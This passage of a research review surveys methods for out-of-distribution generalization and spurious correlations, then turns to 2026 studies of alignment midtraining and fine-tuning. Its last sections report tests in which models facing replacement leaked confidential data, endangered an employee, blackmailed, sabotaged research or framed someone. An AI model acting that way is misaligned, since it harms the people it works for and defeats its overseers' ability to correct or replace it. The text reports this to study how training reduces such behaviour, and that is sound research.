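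Retraining the last layer can't recover a feature the network never learned. Kirichenko and colleagues tested this using images with a handwritten 0 or 1 in the top half and the object to classify in the bottom half. When the digit predicted the label perfectly in training, the networks relied on it completely. A new last layer still recovered the right feature when the bottom half was another digit or a piece of clothing, but not when it was a photograph of a car or truck, which is much harder to learn than a digit. Le, Schlötterer and Seifert applied last-layer retraining to medical data and concluded that it can raise worst-group accuracy but remains susceptible to spurious correlations (*Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, 2023).

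All these methods also need examples of the group that will matter. Kim, Jo and colleagues (2026), in *Distributionally Robust Classification for Multi-Source Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*, test what happens without them by removing the smallest group from the training data and using it as the target.

| Group DRO trained on | Waterbirds | CelebA | Colored MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|
| The other three groups | 61.4 | 63.0 | 3.4 |
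| All groups, including labelled target data | 90.6 | 89.3 | 73.1 |

The guarantee covers only mixtures of the training groups, so it does not apply to a target made up of a group absent from training. On Colored MNIST, models failed almost completely when that group was missing from training, but came close to 75% accuracy, the most that shape allows, when it was included.

### The developer knows what will change

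A developer who has no examples from the target domain may still know how it will differ. They can then use data augmentation to randomize the unreliable feature in the training images. Gao, Sagawa and colleagues point out in *Out-of-Domain Robustness via Targeted Augmentations* (2023) that some features that vary between domains are useful and should be left alone. In wildlife photographs, the exact arrangement of trees identifies only the camera, but the habitat helps to identify the animal, since wild elephants don't live in Guatemalan forests.

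They therefore cut each animal out of its photograph and pasted it onto a background from a camera that had recorded the same species. This randomizes the details of the scene but roughly preserves the habitat. For bird calls, they pasted each call into a recording from the same region and varied the simulated microphone settings. The scores below are macro F1, an average that weights rare and common species equally.

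| Training | Wildlife cameras | Bird calls |
|---|---|---|
| No augmentation | 30.2 | 27.8 |
| Paste onto any background | 34.7 | 33.7 |
| Paste only where the habitat matches | 36.5 | 37.8 |

Preserving the habitat accounts for 1.8 of the 6.3 points gained on cameras and 4.1 of the 10.0 on bird calls. The rest came from randomizing the background, even without preserving the habitat. In tumour detection, the feature to vary was each hospital's stain colour. Varying it raised accuracy on a new hospital to 90.5%, compared with 75.3% for the best of the other methods tested, which included IRM, CORAL and general-purpose augmentation.

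Gao and colleagues explain these gains with a linear regression model in which the source and target domains are random draws from the same distribution. There are D source domains with unlimited data from each, and p features that vary between domains, of which only a few are useful. Let C be the extra target error of a model that ignores all p features. The extra error then depends on the training as follows:

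- Without augmentation, it is at least C · (1 − D/p) when D is smaller than p.
- If augmentation randomizes all p features, it equals C however many domains there are.
- If augmentation randomizes only the spurious features, it shrinks at a rate of about (log D)/D, once D is large enough compared with the number of useful features.

With 5 useful features, 500 spurious ones and 50 source domains, a model trained without augmentation has at least 90% of the extra error C. Targeted augmentation helps because it reduces the problem from 505 features to 5, which 50 domains can cover. In the terms used earlier, the augmentation fixes a failure of identification by supplying an assumption that the source data could not.

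The assumption must be correct, and the developer must be able to act on it. Cutting out animals requires an outline of each one, and varying the stain works because pathologists know how laboratories differ. Mixup and CutMix, which blend or splice images regardless of what they show, lowered performance on some of these datasets. The gains from targeted augmentation shrank to between one and two points when Gao and colleagues started from CLIP, a model pretrained on a very large collection of captioned images.

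### The developer has unlabelled target data

For domain adaptation, Kim and colleagues propose a method that tries to prepare the model for several plausible ways the target inputs could be labelled.

1. Train a network on the source data and keep its featurizer.
2. Draw ten random subsamples, each a fifth the size of the source data, and fit a simple classifier to each one.
3. Let the ten classifiers label the target inputs with probabilities, and combine their answers using whatever weights, within a set limit, make the current model's error largest.
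4. Shift the features of each target input slightly in the direction that increases the error.
5. Update the model to reduce this worst-case error, and repeat from step 3.

The assumption is that some mixture of the ten classifiers labels the target correctly. The table gives accuracy on the target, which is again the smallest group. The main version used ten labelled target examples per class to choose the two limits on the worst case. The stricter version chose them by leave-one-domain-out validation, without target labels.

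| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | Colored MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 48.4 | 35.5 | 0.9 |
| DANN (feature matching) | 35.8 | 23.5 | 0.9 |
| New method, no target labels | 83.3 | 76.0 | 4.9 |
| New method, tuned on target labels | 87.3 | 85.0 | 7.5 |

The gains on Waterbirds and CelebA are large even without target labels. But the target is a single group, such as waterbirds on land, so every image in it has the same label. A classifier that called everything a waterbird would score 100% on that group. We therefore can't tell from target accuracy alone whether the model learned to ignore the background or just became more inclined to answer "waterbird".

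On Colored MNIST, the method's accuracy remained far below the 50% expected from guessing. The assumption fails if all ten classifiers follow colour, because every mixture of them then follows colour too. Using unlabelled target data can even do harm, as when DANN scored 12 to 13 points below standard training on Waterbirds and CelebA. Kim and colleagues attribute such failures to aligning the background or gender instead of the object.

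The evidence is stronger for a shift with no built-in spurious feature. One model was trained on photographs of house numbers and tested on handwritten digits, which include all ten labels. Its accuracy rose from 59.6% to 87.0% with only ten unlabelled target images per digit, again after tuning on a few labelled target images.

### Averaging weights without knowing the shift

SWAD, the weight-averaging method that came first in Yu and colleagues' rankings, uses no information about the target. Cha, Chun and colleagues (*SWAD*, 2021) designed it to find the flat regions described earlier. Once the error on source validation data stops falling, SWAD averages the network's weights from every training step until that error has clearly risen again. The final network uses this average.

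SWAD averaged 66.9% on five DomainBed datasets, compared with the published 63.3% for standard training. But Cha and colleagues trained three times as long on the largest dataset, and their own run of standard training scored 64.2%. The fairer estimate of the gain is therefore 2.7 points, close to the 2.0 to 3.3 points that Yu and colleagues measured independently.

Better in-distribution accuracy does not fully explain SWAD's gain over standard training. On PACS, SWAD and CutMix had almost the same in-distribution accuracy (97.7% and 97.6%), but SWAD scored 87.1% on the target domains, while CutMix scored 83.8%, below standard training's 85.3%.

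Cha and colleagues' theory also shows what the method can't fix. They prove that, with high probability, the target error is less than the sum of three terms:

- the worst source error among all networks with nearly the same weights
- half the average distance between the source and target distributions
- a term that depends on the number of training examples and the complexity of the model

Finding a flat region reduces only the first term. The proof also assumes that one labelling rule is correct in every domain, so the shift changes the inputs but not how inputs relate to labels.

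Flatness may not be the whole explanation, since sharpness-aware minimization, which also seeks flat regions, gained only 0.2 points on PACS. *Diverse Weight Averaging for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2022) offers a different account, which splits the target error into bias and variance. Averaging weights reduces variance, the error that differs between training runs, but not bias, the error that all runs share. Variance dominates when the target contains new kinds of input, such as sketches for a model trained on photographs, while bias dominates when the relation between a feature and the label changes. As this account predicts, weight averaging fails on Colored MNIST, because networks that all rely on colour still do so after averaging.

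### Generative classifiers

The largest gains without target information come from *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* (Li, Kumar and Pathak, 2025). An ordinary classifier learns the probability of a label given the input, p(y | x). A generative classifier learns the probability of the input given the label, p(x | y), and picks the label with the highest p(x | y) · p(y). For images, Li and colleagues trained a diffusion model, which learns to remove noise from pictures of a stated class. To classify an image, they added noise to it, had the model remove the noise given each possible label, and chose the label with the smallest error. For text, they put a class marker at the start of the sequence and chose the class whose marker led the model to predict the words best.

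Generative classifiers address the shrinking gradients described earlier, which leave an ordinary classifier relying on an easy cue such as the background. A generative model has to model the whole image, so it must learn the bird as well. Li and colleagues checked this on CivilComments. In the ordinary classifier, the gradient from the majority of comments soon vanished, while in the generative one it stayed about the same size for the majority and the minority.

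They chose hyperparameters and stopping times by accuracy on in-distribution data, with each class weighted equally. The table gives worst-group accuracy, except for tumour detection, where it gives average accuracy on data from a new hospital.

| Dataset | Standard training | Generative classifier | Change in ID accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 32.2 | 79.4 | +8.0 |
| CelebA | 50.5 | 69.4 | −1.2 |
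| Tumour detection | 78.3 | 90.8 | +3.1 |
| Satellite images | 27.5 | 35.8 | +11.7 |
| CivilComments | 53.3 | 61.4 | −10.8 |

The tumour result is especially impressive because it matches the 90.5% that Gao and colleagues reached by varying the stain colour, even though this method uses no prior knowledge that stains differ.

The size of the Waterbirds gain depends on an unusually weak baseline. Li and colleagues trained every classifier from scratch so that none had an advantage from pretraining, whereas most work on Waterbirds starts from ImageNet weights. In Kirichenko and colleagues' experiments, standard training from ImageNet weights, also without group labels, scored 74.9%. Against that baseline, the lead would shrink from 47 points to fewer than five. The generative classifier did, however, use a pretrained component to compress the images. When Li and colleagues replaced it with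 a simple one fitted to each dataset, accuracy fell to 61.7% on Waterbirds but rose to 93.8% on tumours.

The CelebA gain holds up better. Starting standard training from ImageNet weights did not close the gap in Li and colleagues' comparison, and Kirichenko and colleagues' pretrained baseline scored only 46.9%. On CivilComments, the generative classifier gained eight points in worst-group accuracy but lost almost eleven points on ID data. Its worst-group accuracy was still higher in a control comparison with the same architecture and number of parameters, at 61.4% against 35.7%, so model size does not explain the gain. These classifiers also take a lot of compute to run. Each Waterbirds image requires 200 passes through the network, which Li and colleagues call impractical for now.

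Their simulations show when the advantage disappears. The data had a spurious feature that matched the label 90% of the time and a right feature with adjustable noise. When the noise was low, a linear generative classifier ignored the spurious feature after as few as 16 training examples. With enough noise that the right feature alone would predict the label correctly about 95% of the time, the generative classifier did worse than the ordinary one on both ID and OOD data. The method therefore works when the right feature predicts the label very consistently.

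Colored MNIST violates this condition because shape is a noisy predictor there. A generative approach would also be expected to fail there for a more general reason. If a model learned p(x | y) perfectly on the pooled sources, Bayes' rule would turn it into exactly the p(y | x) that an ideal ordinary classifier learns, and that classifier follows colour. A generative approach can make better use of limited data, but it can't change which rule best predicts the labels in the source data.

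Weight averaging and generative classifiers refute the claim that no method beats standard training without target information. Their gains appear where standard training missed a better rule that fits the source data at least about as well as the rule it learned, as on Waterbirds, where the bird always determines the label. These are the failures of optimization described earlier. Neither method solves the problem when the wrong rule fits the source data better.

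### Predicting which method will work

Since each method depends on its own assumption, a developer would like to know in advance which method to use. In *OOD-Chameleon*, Jiang and Teney (2024) trained a model to choose among five algorithms: standard training, group DRO, oversampling small groups, undersampling large groups, and logit adjustment, which encourages a wider margin for small groups.

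They first built many datasets with known shifts by resampling existing ones such as CelebA. They described each dataset by its size, its input dimension, how easily a model can pick up the spurious feature, and how unbalanced its labels, attributes and combinations of the two are. For example, if 95% of birds appear on the matching background, the spurious correlation has strength 0.95, where 0.5 means no correlation. Then they ran all five algorithms on every dataset and marked an algorithm as suitable if its worst-group error was within five points of the best. They trained the selector to predict these marks from the description alone.

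On new datasets and combinations of shifts, including image and text data, the selected algorithms gave lower worst-group error than any single algorithm used throughout. This supports Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz's view that methods that tie on average can still differ on particular problems.

However, using the selector still requires knowing the shift. Its description of a dataset normally requires labels for the spurious feature, and it measures the shift against a target in which all groups are equally common. Jiang and Teney also state that the selector is not guaranteed to choose well for shifts unlike those in its training data. A developer can use it to choose a method for handling a known spurious feature, but not to predict which feature will be spurious.

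### Methods and their assumptions

The baselines differ in pretraining and model selection, so the gains below are not comparable between rows. All are percentages, with standard training first.

| Method | Assumption | Target information used | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group DRO | The target is a mixture of the labelled training groups | Group labels for training and selection | Waterbirds 85.5 → 87.1, CelebA 79.7 → 86.9, both selected with group labels |
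| Group subsampling | Same, and a small balanced set is enough to learn the task | Group labels for training and selection | Waterbirds 85.5 → 89.1, CelebA 79.7 → 85.6, both selected with group labels |
| Last-layer retraining | The network has already learned the right features | A small set balanced by group | Waterbirds 74.9 → 92.9, CelebA 46.9 → 88.3 |
| Targeted augmentation | The developer can vary the spurious feature without damaging useful ones | Knowledge of what will change | Wildlife cameras 30.2 → 36.5, bird calls 27.8 → 37.8 |
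| Robust adaptation | Some mixture of source classifiers labels the target correctly | Unlabelled target inputs | Waterbirds 48.4 → 83.3, CelebA 35.5 → 76.0, Colored MNIST 0.9 → 4.9 |
| Weight averaging (SWAD) | The correct labelling rule stays the same, and much of the error varies between runs | None | Average of five DomainBed datasets 64.2 → 66.9 |
| Generative classifier | The right feature is a very consistent predictor of the label | None | CelebA 50.5 → 69.4, tumour detection 78.3 → 90.8 |
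| Learned choice of algorithm | The shift resembles earlier ones | Usually labels for the spurious feature | Lower worst-group error than any one fixed algorithm |

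## Does large-scale pretraining solve the problem or hide it?

Scores on domain generalization benchmarks rose sharply once researchers started from models pretrained on images from across the web. *A Broad Study of Pre-training for Domain Generalization and Adaptation* (Kim, Wang and colleagues, 2022) found that simply switching to a state-of-the-art pretrained network beat the best domain adaptation methods by 10.7% on Office-Home and 5.5% on DomainNet.

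CLIP, the model pretrained on captioned images, can classify pictures without training on the source domains. One part of it turns pictures into vectors, and another part does the same for phrases. Training moves each picture's vector toward its own caption's vector and away from those of other captions. To classify a picture, CLIP compares it with phrases such as "a photo of a dog" and picks the closest. Teterwak, Saito and colleagues (2025), in *Is Large-Scale Pretraining the Secret to Good Domain Generalization?*, report that an open version of CLIP scores 71.5% this way on the five DomainBed datasets that aren't made from digits. Models that started from ImageNet weights had reached about 64% with standard training and about 67% with SWAD.

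This jump may have come from broad data teaching features that transfer, so that the model recognizes a dog in a style it has never seen. Or the web data may already contain the target style, in which case the benchmark no longer tests domain generalization. The leak through ImageNet weights that Yu and colleagues measured was a smaller version of the same problem.

### Removing the target style from pretraining

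One way to separate the explanations is to retrain CLIP without the target style. An earlier attempt removed only images that closely resembled test images, and CLIP still did well. But at least 6.4% of the remaining images were sketches, paintings or other renditions, so the model could still learn the style from them. *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024) instead removed all images it identified as being in the target style, using a five-step process.

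1. Take LAION-400M, a public collection of captioned images from the web, and remove near-duplicates, which leaves about 200 million images.
2. Label 19,000 of them by hand as natural (fine texture, as in a photograph), rendition (flat or simplified texture, as in a sketch) or ambiguous.
3. Train classifiers on these labels, and set their thresholds so strictly that 98% of the validation images they assign to a category belong there.
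4. Apply the classifiers to the whole collection. This gives LAION-Natural, with 57 million images, and LAION-Rendition, with 16 million. Everything else is left out.
5. Clean the test sets in the same way. In a sample of 1,000 images from DomainNet's supposedly real photos, 111 were renditions.

They then trained CLIP from scratch on several sets of 57 million images. The table shows average accuracy on the cleaned test sets.

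| Training images | Natural test images | Renditions |
|---|---|---|
| LAION-Natural only | 39.7 | 17.8 |
| LAION-Natural with 13 million images replaced by renditions | 39.0 | 40.8 |
| LAION-Natural with 16 million images replaced by renditions | 38.6 | 42.1 |
| Random sample of the whole collection | 37.0 | 39.6 |

Without renditions in its training data, CLIP lost more than half of its accuracy on renditions and none on natural images. The random sample also contains many ambiguous images, but the two mixed sets do not, so the renditions alone can explain the difference. Adding more natural images didn't help CLIP catch up. At every training set size from 4 million to 57 million images, the model trained only on natural images was about 40% as accurate as its counterpart on most rendition test sets.

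Mayilvahanan and colleagues overstate their results when they conclude that web-scale training "merely creates the illusion of OOD generalization". These test sets have hundreds of classes, so guessing would score under 1%, and 17.8% is far above that (although the filter may have missed a few renditions). They also found that a model trained on more natural images needed far fewer renditions to reach the same accuracy on renditions. Models therefore do learn something from natural images that transfers, but much less than CLIP's original scores suggested.

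They also looked for the mixture that gives the best accuracy on both kinds of image. The paper's main text puts the best ratio of renditions to natural images between 1:3 and 1:1, but a figure caption puts it between 1:1 and 3:1. A 1:1 ratio fits both ranges. The best range hardly changed with the size of the training set.

LAION-Natural leaves out every drawn style at once. In *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?*, Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2025) left out only the target style. With almost only natural images in training, CLIP scored 19.5% on sketches. Adding clip art, paintings and other styles, but no sketches, raised this to 30.1%, and also adding sketches of the tested objects raised it to 44.3%. The other styles alone therefore closed about 43% of the gap between training on almost only natural images and training with sketches included. They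 did not help with quick drawings, the crudest style. Kempf and colleagues attribute this to a lack of internal features shared between quick drawings and the other styles.

Training on part of the target domain could even reduce accuracy. When the training data included sketches of some objects, accuracy on sketches of other objects fell from 30.1% to 28.1%. Kempf and colleagues suspected that the model had learned to associate sketches only with the objects it had seen sketched. When they trained on sketches of objects that were not possible answers in the test, accuracy rose to 36.9%.

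### What fine-tuning adds

Most recent domain generalization methods start from CLIP and fine-tune it on the source domains. Standard fine-tuning makes CLIP worse, lowering its average score from 71.5% to 65.5% in Teterwak and colleagues' tests. The more successful methods limit how much fine-tuning can change the model. MIRO, introduced in *Domain Generalization by Mutual-Information Regularization with Pre-trained Models* (2022), does this by keeping the network's internal features close to the pretrained ones. It beat standard training by 1.7 points in the paper's main comparison, but by 12.6 points when both started from a version of CLIP.

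Teterwak and colleagues asked whether such methods learn anything new from the source domains or mainly preserve what pretraining supplied. For each test image I with correct label text T, they computed an alignment score before any fine-tuning:

score(I, T) = f(I)·f(T) / (|f(I)| |f(T)|),

where f(I) and f(T) are CLIP's vectors for the image and the text. They discarded images below 0.15, because too many had wrong labels, and above 0.4, because these often had the label written in the picture. They called the images above 0.21 "in-pretraining" and the rest "out-of-pretraining". The table shows average accuracy on each part.

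| Method | In-pretraining | Out-of-pretraining |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP without fine-tuning | 79.0 | 48.1 |
| Standard training | 71.1 | 47.0 |
| CORAL | 70.6 | 45.8 |
| SWAD | 78.6 | 51.1 |
| MIRO | 81.7 | 52.4 |
| MIRO with weight averaging | 84.1 | 57.2 |
| CLIPood | 84.7 | 57.1 |
| Trained on all domains, including the target | 91.0 | 75.8 |

CLIPood, one of the newest methods in the comparison, averages the fine-tuned weights with CLIP's original ones. CORAL falls below standard training on both parts. (Each method ran with the settings its inventors recommend, so this comparison is less strict than DomainBed's.)

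On the in-pretraining images of Office-Home and PACS, the best methods beat even the model trained on the target, by 91.4% to 88.5% and 98.1% to 97.8% respectively. But CLIP without fine-tuning also beats that model, with 88.9% and 98.5%, so most of this success comes from pretraining.

On the out-of-pretraining images, the best method is almost 19 points behind the model trained on the target. The target-trained model itself does 15 points worse on these images than on the others, so part of the difficulty is in the images themselves. Terra Incognita, the wildlife camera dataset, also accounts for much of the gap. On the other four datasets, CLIPood still trails the target-trained model by more on out-of-pretraining images (7.6 points) than on in-pretraining ones (0.4 points), but the difference is smaller than in the averages across all five.

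The names of the two parts are also misleading, because the score measures how well CLIP already connects an image with its label, not whether CLIP trained on similar images. When Teterwak and colleagues searched LAION-400M for the closest match to each test image, the similarity of that match predicted accuracy only weakly. Images with low alignment scores often showed small objects in busy scenes.

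They conclude that current methods mainly use pretrained features instead of learning new ones. Yet CLIPood improves on unmodified CLIP by 9.0 points on the out-of-pretraining images, compared with 5.7 on the others. Some of that improvement is an artefact, because the split selects images that CLIP handles badly. Still, CLIPood probably learned something from the source domains.

### Biases that pretraining does not remove

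Pretraining can help a model with inputs unlike anything in the fine-tuning data. It does much less when the fine-tuning data contain a misleading correlation. Cohen-Wang, Vendrow and Mądry (2024), in *Ask Your Distribution Shift if Pre-Training is Right for You*, prove this for logistic regression, a simple linear classifier. If the fine-tuning inputs vary only in some directions, gradient descent ends at the weights

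w = w* + (the part of the initial weights perpendicular to those directions),

where w* depends only on the fine-tuning data.

For example, suppose an input has one number for shape and one for darkness, and every fine-tuning photo was taken in full daylight, so darkness is always 0. Fine-tuning never changes the weight on darkness, so its pretrained value determines what the model does at night. But if the photos vary in darkness, and the dark ones mostly show cats, fine-tuning sets both weights and the pretrained values no longer matter.

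Large networks showed the same pattern. Cohen-Wang and colleagues compared pretrained models' OOD accuracy with the accuracy predicted from their ID accuracy, using models trained from scratch as the baseline. Pretrained models scored well above the prediction when the target contained tinted or upside-down images, which were absent from fine-tuning. They stayed close to it when tint was correlated with the label in fine-tuning but not in the target.

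The remedy for such a bias is better fine-tuning data, and pretraining reduces the amount needed because the data no longer have to supply variety. Cohen-Wang and colleagues fine-tuned a model to recognize hair colour on only 64 examples chosen to remove the bias. This model was more robust than one fine-tuned on the entire CelebA dataset.

Models can also learn misleading correlations from web data. In *Escaping the SpuriVerse*, Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025) collected 124 of them from GPT-4o's mistakes on questions about images. For example, a model may see an umbrella and answer that it is raining, although the sun is shining. To confirm each correlation, they generated ten images with the misleading feature and ten without it, and kept it only if at least one of three models did at least 30 points worse on the images with the feature.

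Yang and colleagues tested 15 models on the original 124 questions, and none scored above 37.9%, where guessing would score 40.7%. The low scores are partly a result of how the questions were chosen, since all of them were ones GPT-4o had got wrong. The fine-tuning experiment, which trained two open models on some of the correlations and tested them on others, is more informative.

| Fine-tuning data | Unseen correlations, Llama | Unseen correlations, Qwen | Ordinary questions, Llama | Ordinary questions, Qwen |
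|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.6 | 35.2 | 73.4 | 81.2 |
| Ordinary questions | 48.8 | 34.4 | 71.2 | 79.8 |
| Generated images with misleading features | 80.0 | 78.4 | 56.8 | 67.2 |
| Both | 71.2 | 64.8 | 64.7 | 74.5 |

Training on varied misleading features nearly doubled Llama's accuracy on unseen ones and more than doubled Qwen's, but it lowered accuracy on ordinary questions by 14 to 17 points. Adding ordinary questions to the training data roughly halved that drop and kept most of the gain.

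Yang and colleagues suggest that the models learned a general skill of looking at the whole scene, and that they lost accuracy elsewhere because they normally depend on shortcuts. But the models may instead have learned to distrust the obvious answer, since the most obvious cue in every generated training image pointed to a wrong one. That rule would raise accuracy on unseen misleading features and lower it on ordinary questions, as happened. The experiment also used target information, since the developers knew that the test would contain misleading cues. Simply telling Qwen in the prompt to watch for such cues raised its accuracy on the original questions from 37.9% to 51.6%, without lowering its accuracy on ordinary ones.

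### Measuring distance from everything the model has seen

A situation can be missing from a model's fine-tuning data and still be familiar from pretraining. For a pretrained model, "out of distribution" therefore only makes sense relative to all of its training data.

Test data collected after a model was trained can still come from a domain the model knows. In *A Later Test Set Is Not a New Domain*, Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026) tested forecasting models on measurements from 2026, after every model in the comparison had been released. The largest gain over classical methods, a 28% lower error, was on visits to Wikipedia pages. Such data made up most of the pretraining set of one family of models, TimesFM. When TimesFM and a rival family were compared on the same series, TimesFM ranked 0.53 places higher on Wikipedia data but only 0.09 places higher elsewhere. No model could have memorized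 the test data, but TimesFM had already learned how such series behave. This evidence rests mainly on one familiar domain, so other differences between the families could contribute to the gap.

Language models raise the same difficulty. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) reports that some public models, when shown a few benchmark questions, reproduced other questions from the same test set word for word, with the correct answers. Paraphrases are harder to catch. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (2026), Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues searched the training data of Olmo 3, an open model, for items that pose the same problem as a test item in different words. They found at least one for every problem in MBPP, a set of short programming tasks, and no standard filter removed more than 6.5% of the matches.

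Such items also raise scores on test questions that they don't duplicate. Spiesberger and colleagues fine-tuned Olmo 3 on reworded versions of half of MuSR, a reasoning benchmark, and accuracy rose by about 20 points on both halves. It did not rise on a related benchmark of detective puzzles, but that comparison is weak because the model scored near chance there. A held-out half of a benchmark is therefore a poor substitute for a new domain.

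However, a measure of distance has to reflect what a model must do in the target, as well as the target's subject matter. Shaheen, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Surprising Generalization Properties of Tabular Foundation Models*, pretrained models to predict one column of a table from the others, using a single table for each model. A model pretrained only on a table of pixel values from handwritten digits could predict house prices in California when given some labelled examples. Pretraining on a table from the same field as the test gave no extra benefit. The number of different prediction tasks the model had practised mattered most.

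This distinction affects how to interpret alignment experiments. In the cheese experiment, the fine-tuning chats never mentioned art or politics, but ordinary web text discusses both at length and often links them to a liking for American things. The test was far from the fine-tuning data but probably close to the pretraining data. A language model has also learned a great deal about human values before alignment fine-tuning begins, so good behaviour on a new topic may show only that fine-tuning brought out what the model had already learned. Such behaviour is much weaker evidence about how a model would act in the dangerous situations Carlsmith describes, because pretraining text contains stories and arguments about those situations but no record of how a sufficiently capable model behaved in them.

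## Can teaching a model principles control its behaviour in situations it was not trained on?

In 2026, researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI published four studies of whether training can improve a language model's behaviour in situations the training didn't cover. Three reported large improvements and one reported almost none. Anthropic's two studies taught principles through documents or well-reasoned answers. The successful OpenAI study rewarded good behaviour without explaining it.

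### Two values from the same examples

For the cheese experiment, Li and colleagues wrote two model specs, documents that describe how a model should behave. Both explained tastes such as a preference for cream cheese over Brie, but one attributed them to affordability and the other to a liking for American things. The researchers generated varied documents about each spec and trained one copy of Llama 3.1-8B, a small open model, on each set. Both copies then went through the same fine-tuning on cheese.

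Afterwards, the affordability copy favoured affordable items in areas such as art, transport and fashion, and the American copy favoured pro-American positions on economic and cultural questions. These results are averages over four training runs. Copies trained on the documents but not on the cheese chats showed the same preferences more weakly, so the chats strengthened whichever value the documents had linked to the cheeses.

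*Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* applies the same idea to an invented world of trading ships, about which pretraining should have taught a model little. The model has to assign crews to voyages. It can choose the cheapest crew, or it can follow a charter and choose by crews' qualifications and how few voyages they have had. The researchers trained GLM-4.5-Air, an open model with about 110 billion parameters, on 190 million tokens (words or parts of words) of documents about dispatchers who follow one of these policies. They then fine-tuned it on 8,192 examples where both policies lead to the same choice, and tested it on cases where they differ.

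In a second version, they replaced 164 of the examples, or 2%, with cases that fit only the opposing policy.

| Policy in the documents | Followed after ambiguous examples only | Followed after 2% conflicting examples |
|---|---|---|
| Charter | 90% | 13% |
| Price | 92% | 46% |

The researchers conclude that midtraining is brittle, since fewer than 100,000 tokens of examples overrode 190 million tokens of documents. But the new examples also changed which policy fits the data best. Both policies matched every example at first, but after the change, following the charter matched 98% of the examples and following price matched 100%. Training that minimizes error should then favour price, just as it favours colour in Colored MNIST. Midtraining can determine which of two values a model learns when both fit the data equally well, but here it could not outweigh a difference of two percentage points.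 Real alignment data probably contain many such differences, because raters sometimes reward the wrong answer.

Chatting with the two charter-trained models did not reveal that one now usually chose by price, because both described and endorsed the charter at about the same rate.

A harder test is whether documents can teach a rule that the fine-tuning never demonstrates. In another experiment, the fine-tuning examples all followed the charter but demonstrated only five of its seven clauses. The models learned those five with or without the documents about the charter. On the other two, the documents raised GLM-4.5-Air's compliance from 19% to 53% and that of a smaller model, Gemma 3 27B, from 26% to 37%. The gains shrank when the documents described the two clauses without worked examples. In a separate experiment with an invented programming language, the models' use of undemonstrated rules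 fell during fine-tuning.

These experiments mostly used one training run per condition. The researchers also expect that AI companies have better midtraining methods than the public ones copied in the experiments.

### From conversations to agents

Li and colleagues also tried their method on the agentic misalignment test, which poses a more serious problem. A model works as a company's email agent and discovers from its messages that it may be replaced. It can try to prevent this by leaking confidential data or putting an employee in danger. The fine-tuning data contained only short conversations in which a user asks one question and the model answers.

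The spec for this experiment explains why fear of shutdown can distort judgement and why a model with limited knowledge should not reason that the ends justify the means. It also draws on Buddhist ideas about impermanence. Li and colleagues therefore knew roughly what kind of failure to expect, which is a form of target information.

The experiment compared midtraining with deliberative alignment, an OpenAI method that trains a model to reason through a written safety specification before it answers. The full method combines supervised fine-tuning (training on example answers) with reinforcement learning, which rewards the model's own attempts, but the baseline used only supervised fine-tuning. The table shows how often each model misbehaved.

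| Training | Qwen2.5-32B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| No added alignment training | 68% | 54% |
| Deliberative alignment baseline | 48% | 14% |
| Midtraining, then alignment fine-tuning | 5% | 7% |

Midtraining beat the baseline by 43 points on Qwen2.5-32B but by only 7 on Qwen3-32B, where the baseline had already removed most of the misbehaviour.

The gap also depended on the amount of fine-tuning data. Li and colleagues varied this from 1,250 to 80,000 examples while keeping the documents fixed at 41 million tokens. With midtraining, a model needed 10 to 60 times fewer examples to reach a given result. But on Qwen3-32B, the baseline caught up once it had enough data, and both methods came close to zero misbehaviour. Midtraining may only reduce the data needed in that case, or the test may be too easy to show a remaining difference. This comparison used one training run.

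In the cheese experiment, midtraining came before the model had learned to act as an assistant. Li and colleagues reversed this order in the agentic tests because, as they explained in a discussion of their work, they wanted to know whether midtraining could improve finished models. The two experiments therefore test somewhat different uses of the method.

Another experiment tested whether documents should explain values or list more rules. Three specs shared the same five rules. One stated only the rules, another added the reasons for them, and the third added detailed subrules of about the same length as the reasons. Both additions reduced misbehaviour, but reasons did more to prevent one fault, in which a model reinterprets its safety policy to justify causing harm. On Qwen2.5-32B, this fault fell from 20% to 2% with reasons and to 12% with subrules. On Qwen3-32B, it fell from 6% to 0%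 with reasons and to 2% with subrules.

De la Fuente and Conmy (2026), in *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models*, checked whether this kind of alignment has side effects and whether it lasts. They found that Li and colleagues' trained models did worse on GPQA, a test of difficult science questions, and they attribute this to fine-tuning on answers written by a different model, Claude. When they repeated the fine-tuning and mixed in some of Qwen's own answers to unrelated requests, most of the lost accuracy returned and misbehaviour stayed low, so the model had not become safer simply by becoming less capable.

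They then continued training Li and colleagues' released models on harmless, unrelated material. At its worst point, the model that had received only alignment fine-tuning lost 88% of its improvement, while the one that had also received midtraining lost 39%. If training had lowered misbehaviour from 50% to 10%, for example, these losses would raise it again to about 45% and 26% respectively. Each figure comes from a single run, but the difference is large enough to suggest that midtraining makes the improvement more durable. The losses also show that further training can undo alignment even when the material is harmless.

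### Copies of the test and better reasons

Kutasov and colleagues did not yet know why Claude 4 had resorted to blackmail in tests when they first tried to stop it. They generated thousands of scenarios that closely resembled the tests, kept the responses in which the model did not misbehave, and trained Claude Sonnet 4 on those responses. The table shows the average rate of misbehaviour over three tests: blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime.

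| Added training data | Tokens | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Near-copies of the tests | 30 million | 15% |
| Near-copies with better-reasoned responses | about 30 million | about 3% |
| The same, with more data | 85 million | about 1% |
| Ethical advice to users | 3 million | about 1% |

To get better-reasoned responses, they generated the data with added instructions, such as to act transparently and respect established rules, then removed these instructions before training. The model did the right thing in both sets of near-copies, but in the better set it also discussed why.

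In the advice data, the user faces the dilemma and the model only gives advice. In one example, a security architect for a power grid asks whether to let automatic defences act more often without human approval. Claude declines to name a threshold and suggests first finding out why an earlier automatic response cut off 47,000 customers. These chats involve no tools and no threat to the model, but 3 million tokens of them worked as well as 85 million tokens of near-copies.

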